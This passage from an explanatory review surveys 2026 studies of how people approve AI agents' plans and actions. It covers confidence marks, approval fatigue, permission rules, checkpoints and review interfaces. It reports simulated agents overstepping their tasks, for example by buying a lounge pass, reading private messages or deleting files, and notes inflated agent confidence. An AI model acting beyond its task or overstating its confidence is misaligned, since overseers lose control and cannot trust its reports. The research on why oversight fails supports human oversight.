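Leaving out a difficult step can make a plan look better. Suppose the employee's company must approve the trip before she travels and approves 70% of such trips. A complete plan would list "Get approval (70%)" as a sixth step, and the marks would multiply to 41%. The incomplete plan shows only five 90% marks, which multiply to 59%, although it is no more likely to succeed. An approver who compared the two plans by their marks would choose the incomplete one.

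A confidence score for the whole plan, based on complete runs, would account for missing steps, but it wouldn't show the approver what they are. Uncertainty marks on the listed steps might also draw attention away from the missing ones, just as marking some words of an answer in red may have made the rest look verified. Nobody tested for that effect in these experiments.

### Approving one action at a time

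*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether asking approvers about each action is safer, given how much they can overlook in a plan. In the study, 113 Americans who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven overstepped them, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Each request described the action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved.

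One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They approved 94% of the required actions but also 40.3% of the requests that overstepped the task (96 of 238). The formula above gives an AUROC of 0.77, so they could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well. The participants in *Plan-Then-Execute*, by contrast, could not tell good plans from flawed ones. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that single actions are easier to judge, though a request to buy a $25 lounge pass is more concrete than most steps in a plan.

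Not all of the 96 approvals were mistakes, because Yan counted any action beyond the stated tasks as overstepping, even one a user might welcome. The most often approved was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. Without it, the approval rate falls to 66 of 204, or 32%. At the other extreme, seven people let the agent post publicly that they were travelling.

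For a second group, a language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that overstepped. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| Group | Overstepping actions approved when asked | Overstepping actions carried out |
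|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action (34 people) | 96 of 238 (40%) | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| Model decided which actions to ask about (44) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| Users' own rules decided (35) | 133 of 199 (67%) | 148 of 245 (60%) |

The rule-setters saw a request only if they had chosen "ask" for that kind of action. Their "never" rules had already blocked 31 overstepping actions, many of which they would presumably have denied, and their "allow" rules had let 15 through. The 67% therefore leaves out the cases in which people felt most strongly, so the approval rates don't show that setting rules makes people careless.

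Counting every overstepping action removes this problem. The rule-setters still let through a larger share of these actions than people who decided on every action, by about 20 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% interval 8–32). The reason is unclear because the groups also differed in how many requests they saw, when they made their decisions and which actions ran automatically. More than half of the rule-setters also joined after random assignment had ended. Among the people recruited before then, the gap was similar, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had set rules.

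Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle some of the actions that would come up in it. In 56 cases, a rule-setter who had answered "never" about an overstepping action was later asked to approve it, and in 24 of those cases they did. People's earlier answers were a poor guide to what they approved, though the request may have seemed more reasonable in context, or the earlier answer may not have been firm.

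### An accurate mark seen many times a day

The permission experiment didn't measure approval fatigue, which means paying less attention to requests as they accumulate, though it is sometimes relevant to it. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes. People who decided on every action saw the most requests and approved the smallest share of the overstepping ones. Fatigue would produce the opposite, but because of the differences between the groups, this result isn't evidence against it. Yan suggests only that fatigue might appear in longer use.

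The evidence on people who use agents at work is self-reported. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permission requests they get from coding agents. Their decisions depended partly on how familiar they were with the agent, how risky the action was and whether it fitted the task. How closely they checked depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. They also cite earlier research on habituation to security warnings, in which people paid less attention after repeated exposure.

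Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that current agents wear down the attention that oversight depends on. This is plausible, but they base the claim on other people's research and didn't test it themselves.

A reliable agent could encourage people to approve its plans without reading them. If 95% of its plans succeed, an approver who stops reading them has about a 60% chance of seeing no failure in the next ten (0.95<sup>10</sup>). Each success seems to confirm that she didn't need to read the plan.

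The cost of ignoring an accurate mark can be calculated for agent B, which marked half its plans 90% and half 30%, and was right about both. At the stakes used earlier, an approver who followed its marks would gain €1,500 per 100 plans, while one who approved everything would lose €3,000. Suppose she looks at the mark on a share *a* of the plans, regardless of what it shows, and approves the rest unread. Her average result per 100 plans is

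$$1500a - 3000(1-a) = 4500a - 3000$$

The approver has to look at two-thirds of the marks to break even. If she looks at a quarter of them, she loses €1,875, and her decisions have an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.81 for the agent. She would do better if she noticed low marks even when she wasn't reading carefully, which is a reason to make them look clearly different from high ones.

This calculation shows the effect inattention would have, but it doesn't measure how inattentive approvers are. The experiments measured trust in flawed plans, missed errors in explanations and approvals of unrequested actions. None of them tracked whether people still noticed an accurate confidence mark after hundreds of approvals. Evidence from security warnings and practitioners' reports suggests only indirectly that they would notice it less. A developer who monitored only the agent's calibration and discrimination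 could not detect this change, because both would stay the same even if every approver stopped looking at the mark.

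## Which changes to the display or the review have been tested

A better-calibrated number can't help an approver who trusts any tidy plan or has stopped looking at the uncertainty marks. Researchers have therefore tried changing the review itself, by requiring people to answer questions about the plan, stopping the agent partway for a check, having the agent ask about an unclear request, or reorganising the material people inspect. Few of these studies include a confidence display, so they offer more evidence on how to improve a review than on how to correct a misread percentage.

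### Questions about the plan

An interface can require an approver to answer a question about a plan before continuing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried two kinds of question on plans for writing tasks. For assumption questions, they asked people to pick a step and work out what the AI had taken for granted in proposing it, either by choosing from a list or by writing their own answer. For "what if" questions, they asked people to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed.

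For the Lisbon trip, an assumption question about "Buy the flight" might lead the employee to notice that the plan is based on her flying home the evening the conference ends, and might also prompt her to supply information the agent lacks. A "what if" question might make her consider what would happen to the hotel booking if the flight sold out. Both questions are meant to stop people from accepting a plan just because it reads well.

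Ghosh and colleagues randomly assigned 214 people in Britain and the United States to answer assumption questions, "what if" questions, both or neither. Everyone reviewed the same five plans, along with the drafts that the AI had written from them. Three plans contained a planted error:

- the plan for analysing product reviews had an incorrect step;
- the plan for reorganising council minutes lacked an essential step;
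- the plan for summarising a news article had irrelevant extra steps.

The plans for a library notice and a persuasive essay were sound. Each draft followed its plan, so any error in the plan carried over into the draft. People rated how ready the plan and draft were, answered the questions that came with them, rated them again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted it as overreliance when people accepted a flawed plan or draft in their feedback.

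People who answered assumption questions overrelied least, and people who answered "what if" questions overrelied most. The difference between these groups was statistically significant, with a Cramér's V of 0.19. This measure of effect size runs from 0 to 1, and for two groups and a yes-or-no outcome it is

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N}}$$

where χ² is the test statistic and *N* the number of judgements. With groups of nearly equal size, a V of 0.19 means that their rates of overreliance differed by at most about 19 percentage points. But neither group differed significantly from the people who answered no questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence for choosing assumption questions over "what if" questions than for asking questions at all.

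Even the difference between the two kinds of question is less certain than it looks. The reported χ² of 10.25 implies about 285 judgements, or three flawed plans for each of the 95 people in the two groups, so the test treated each person's three judgements as independent. A second analysis, which allowed for repeated judgements and differences between people, put the groups in the opposite order. It estimated that people gave accurate feedback 33% of the time after assumption questions, 52% after no questions and 58% after "what if" questions.

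Ghosh and colleagues don't explain this reversal. The second analysis also reversed the effect of flawed plans, which made people less accurate in the main results but more accurate in this analysis. It may therefore have predicted wrong answers instead of right ones. If so, it supports the assumption questions, but their benefit remains in doubt until the researchers clarify which outcome the analysis predicted.

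Answering the questions took people little extra effort. Overall workload didn't differ significantly between the four groups, though people found answering assumption questions less demanding than answering both kinds (a small effect, *r* = 0.12). They rated "what if" questions as more helpful than assumption questions, but not significantly so. How helpful people find the questions is a poor guide to whether they reduce overreliance, since people rated the two kinds together as most helpful, yet those who answered both didn't overrely significantly less than any other group.

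Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the questions might help. Five of them read the draft before the plan, and three used the plan only for reference. The questions prompted people to return to steps they had skipped. One person had skimmed a draft without knowing how to check it, then noticed that a step assumed access to information missing from the source material.

The same questions might work less well at an approval gate, where the reviewer has no draft to compare with the plan. They might also do little to help reviewers notice missing steps, since both kinds of question start from a step already on the list. The experiment included only one plan with a missing step, and the researchers did not compare types of error.

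### Confirmation during the run

An agent can stop at chosen points and ask the person to confirm that its work so far is correct, instead of asking for one decision at the start. The person then judges completed work instead of a forecast, and has fewer steps to combine when estimating the plan's chance of success. Once the employee has confirmed the first two steps of the Lisbon plan, its chance of success rises from 59% to 73%, if the steps are independent. If she wrongly believes that the chance is 90% both before and after confirming them, her error falls from 31 points to 17.

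In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise commercial and open-source agents on five tasks each. People usually followed the same four stages. They checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, read through the run from the beginning to find the problem. They then corrected the first wrong step and waited while the agent redid everything from that point.

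The researchers turned this pattern into a model of how long supervision takes. If the agent has taken *n* steps since the last check, and each succeeds with probability *p* when the earlier ones have, the expected time for the next check and any repairs is

$$t_{\text{confirm}} + \sum_{m=1}^{n} p^{\,m-1}(1-p)\Bigl[m\,t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + (n-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}}\Bigr]$$

Here *m* is the position of the first wrong step. The person has to inspect *m* steps to find it, and the agent has to redo that step and all the later ones. The full model also lets each step have its own probability and includes the time for the rest of the task. It works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimise the total.

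In the Lisbon plan, if the employee checks only at the end, the agent will have to redo 1.3 steps on average after its first attempt. An extra check after the second step reduces this to 0.85. Without counting the time saved on diagnosis, the extra check is worthwhile if redoing a step takes more than about twice as long as confirming.

If the steps actually succeed only 70% of the time, the extra check is worthwhile once redoing a step takes about 1.3 times as long as confirming it. Software that relied on an agent's inflated confidence would therefore schedule too few checks. Zhou and colleagues instead used success rates estimated from earlier agent runs, so participants didn't have to interpret a percentage.

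A test of the model had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The agent's assumed success rate was 87.5–93% per step, and each task had 8 to 16 steps, so only about a third of whole tasks would succeed. Each person completed every kind of task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with checks along the way. These six runs each contained a planted error, and a seventh run had no error.

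Checks along the way reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%). The time fell by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 people, 39 (81%) preferred the checks along the way to a single check at the end.

Zhou and colleagues report time and preference, but not how often people confirmed work that contained an error. In a survey, 81% agreed that the extra checks reduced errors, but this was only their impression. Each confirmation took 38% less time than a check at the end, which the researchers attribute to having fewer steps to consider. Skimming could also explain the shorter time, although the planted errors may have discouraged it, since people encountered an error in six of their seven runs.

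In five of the first study's 40 tasks, people failed to identify an error. In two of these, the agent had booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and people couldn't tell whether that counted as a mistake. In the other three, which were in the cooking game, they saw that something had gone wrong but couldn't find where.

Also, the only harm an error does in the model is lost time. An agent can redo an image edit, but it can't simply redo the purchase of a non-refundable flight. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks for high-stakes actions. If such a check comes before the purchase, the employee has to judge a forecast again, although she can see the actual flight and fare.

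### A question in place of a percentage

Low confidence can have causes that call for different responses. If the agent displays 50% beside "Buy the flight", it may be having trouble with the airline's website, or it may not know whether the employee wants to return on Friday or Saturday. In the first case she should watch the purchase closely, while in the second she only has to answer a question. She can't tell from the percentage which case she is in.

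In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents rate at every step how likely their chosen action was to advance the task (action confidence) and how incomplete the user's request seemed (request uncertainty). Request uncertainty ranged from 0 for a fully specified request to 1 for one that lacked critical details. When it reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification before doing anything else.

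A good question from the agent can help much more than an accurate percentage. The earlier plan with four steps at 95% and one at 50% has a 41% chance of success if the steps are independent. If the weak step is doubtful only because the agent doesn't know the return date, answering one question might raise that step to 95% and the whole plan to 77%, just above the 75% approval threshold used earlier. By contrast, in a plan with five steps at 90%, raising one step to 99% increases the chance of success only from 59% to 65%.

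Matsnev tested the method on simulated household tasks and online shopping, using five language models. He made about half of the requests vague by deleting details, such as the colour of a product or the place to put a mug. If the agent asked about a vague request, the software gave it the full version. He compared the method with two others in which the agent could ask questions but stated only a single confidence figure. One of these also kept past figures in the agent's record of the task.

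The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of queried requests that really were vague) with recall (the share of vague requests that the agent queried):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On the household tasks, separating the two figures raised the average F1 score by 73% over the simpler alternative and by 36% over the one that kept past figures. The table gives averages calculated from each model's results. Its last row shows the score of an agent that asks about every request, assuming exactly half the requests are vague.

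| Method | Household F1 | Household decisions correct | Shopping F1 | Shopping decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single confidence figure | 0.39 | 58% | 0.18 | 32% |
| Single figure, with past figures kept | 0.50 | 63% | 0.21 | 29% |
| Separate figures | 0.68 | 68% | 0.46 | 49% |
| Asking every time | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

The improvement is less impressive when compared with the last row, because asking every time gives almost the same F1 score on household tasks and a better one on shopping. The separate figures did help agents decide when to ask about household tasks, where 68% of their decisions were correct. On shopping tasks, the agents did no better than one that always or never asked. This may be because a missing colour is harder to recognise as a gap than a missing destination, since some shoppers don't mind which colour they get.

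The agents also made different kinds of mistakes. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked about only 48% of the vague requests, but 94% of the requests it asked about were vague. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked about 93% of the vague requests, but 41% of the requests it asked about were already clear. An approver using GPT-5.1 would have to find about half the gaps herself. With DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, she would answer many unnecessary questions and might stop reading them carefully.

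Adding the second figure may have made the agents slightly worse at their tasks. Across the study's five sets of tasks, average success was 28.6% with the simplest method and 27.0% with separate figures, a difference small enough that it could be chance. But GPT-5.1's success on simulated copies of real websites fell from 32% to 19%. Matsnev argues that agents spent too much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear. GPT-5.1's action confidence also remained much too high, so the method doesn't correct that percentage for an approver who still sees it.

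The study had no human participants, and its simulated user always supplied exactly the missing details. A real user might misunderstand the question or not know the answer. The study shows that some agents can detect some vague requests, but it didn't test whether approvers make better decisions when a question replaces a percentage.

### Help with deciding what to inspect

An approver who sees several items marked as uncertain still has to work out what is wrong with each one and which to check first. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people do this with long AI-written texts. The tool groups uncertain content into items to inspect and ranks them by priority. For each item, it gives options for responding and information to help the reader judge the problem.

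The design came from watching 12 people read AI-written biographies and explanations of events and scientific ideas. They doubted single dates, whole paragraphs, and sometimes whether two statements were consistent. One reader noticed that a text dated the first detection of something to 1968 after saying that people had observed it in 1054. A confidence mark on either sentence alone wouldn't reveal that conflict. Plans can contain similar conflicts, such as a flight that lands at 11 p.m. and a transfer booked for 8 p.m., even though each step may look fine on its own.

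In the main study, 18 people used both U-Lens and an interface with ordinary confidence marks to check texts under a limited budget. With U-Lens they checked more efficiently, divided their effort better and reported a lower workload. This is evidence that organised help can be better than bare marks when attention is limited. But these gains alone don't show that people's judgements became more accurate, because people can check more efficiently and still make as many mistakes about what to accept. The texts were also finished answers, which a reader can compare with outside sources, whereas a plan describes actions that haven't happened yet.

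*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people can check an agent's work faster without judging it better. It reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, the agent whose plan review was described at the start. In the first, people used the ordinary interface for tasks that included the aquarium prices and recipes mentioned earlier. The final result was wrong in ten of twelve attempts at the aquarium task and five of ten at the recipe task. People found the record of the agent's work long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that had large effects. One person believed a log that listed three items added to a shopping basket, although the browser showed only two.

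The second study compared three summaries of a finished run. People found the most errors with a summary organised around what the task required, and the fewest with a flowchart of what the agent had done. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had been reasonable. People approving a plan see little except the process, so they may make the same mistake.

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They measured its effects in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

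| Outcome | Effect of the new interface (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Time taken to find errors | −0.65 (faster) |
| Accuracy | 0.18 (no meaningful change) |
| Confidence in the agent when people missed an error | 0.85 (higher) |

The increase in confidence was larger than the gain in speed, and it appeared when people missed an error, which is when confidence did most harm. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.85 means that the average person who missed an error with the new interface was more confident than about 80% of those who missed one with the old interface. The study had only 12 people, so it could have failed to detect a moderate improvement in accuracy, and its estimates for speed and confidence are rough.

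This interface and the questions tested by Ghosh and colleagues both direct attention to the agent's assumptions, but the interface listed them, while the questions made people work them out or choose between them. A ready-made list may reassure people that somebody has already done the checking, much as the diagram of arguments may have done in the medical experiment. The two studies differ in too many ways to establish this. To test it directly, researchers could give one group a list of a plan's assumptions, ask another group to identify them, and compare how many flawed plans each group approved.

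### What the remedies leave untouched

The table compares the five remedies by the problem each one addresses.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What improved | Main cost or doubt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about assumptions | Accepting a plausible plan unexamined | Less overreliance than with "what if" questions | No significant gain over asking nothing | Ghosh and colleagues |
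| Checks during the run | Relying on one early forecast | 13.54% less time | No reported rate of wrong confirmations | Zhou and colleagues |
| Clarifying questions | Confusing a vague request with a difficult action | Better detection of vague household requests | Many missed or unnecessary questions, and no human test | Matsnev |
| Prioritised items to inspect | Not knowing what to check or why | More efficient checking and lower workload | Tested on texts, not plans | Mei and colleagues |
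| List of requirements and assumptions | Getting lost in a long record | Errors found faster | More confidence when people missed an error | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |

None of the remedies helps an approver work out which event a percentage describes. Matsnev's two figures are clearly defined, but only the software used them. Showing frequencies instead of percentages would help only if the wording included a definition of success.

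Reviewers also still have to combine the uncertainty of several steps. Checks during a run leave fewer steps to combine, but they don't help reviewers decide whether to start the run. None of these studies tested the aids discussed earlier, such as a running total beside the steps.

None of the five remedies helps the approver set her approval threshold. The model by Zhou and colleagues measures only time, so it treats a spoiled image and a lost fare alike if they take equally long to fix. Correcting a displayed score for the way people weigh probabilities doesn't account for how much a failure would harm the particular user. The remedies also don't warn a user whose tasks are harder than the ones used for calibration.

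The experiments were too short to show what happens when a remedy becomes routine. People spent about an hour with the questions about plans and about 15 minutes with the checks during a run. Someone who answers the same assumption question every working day might start clicking the first option without considering it, and the question would then only add a click before approval.
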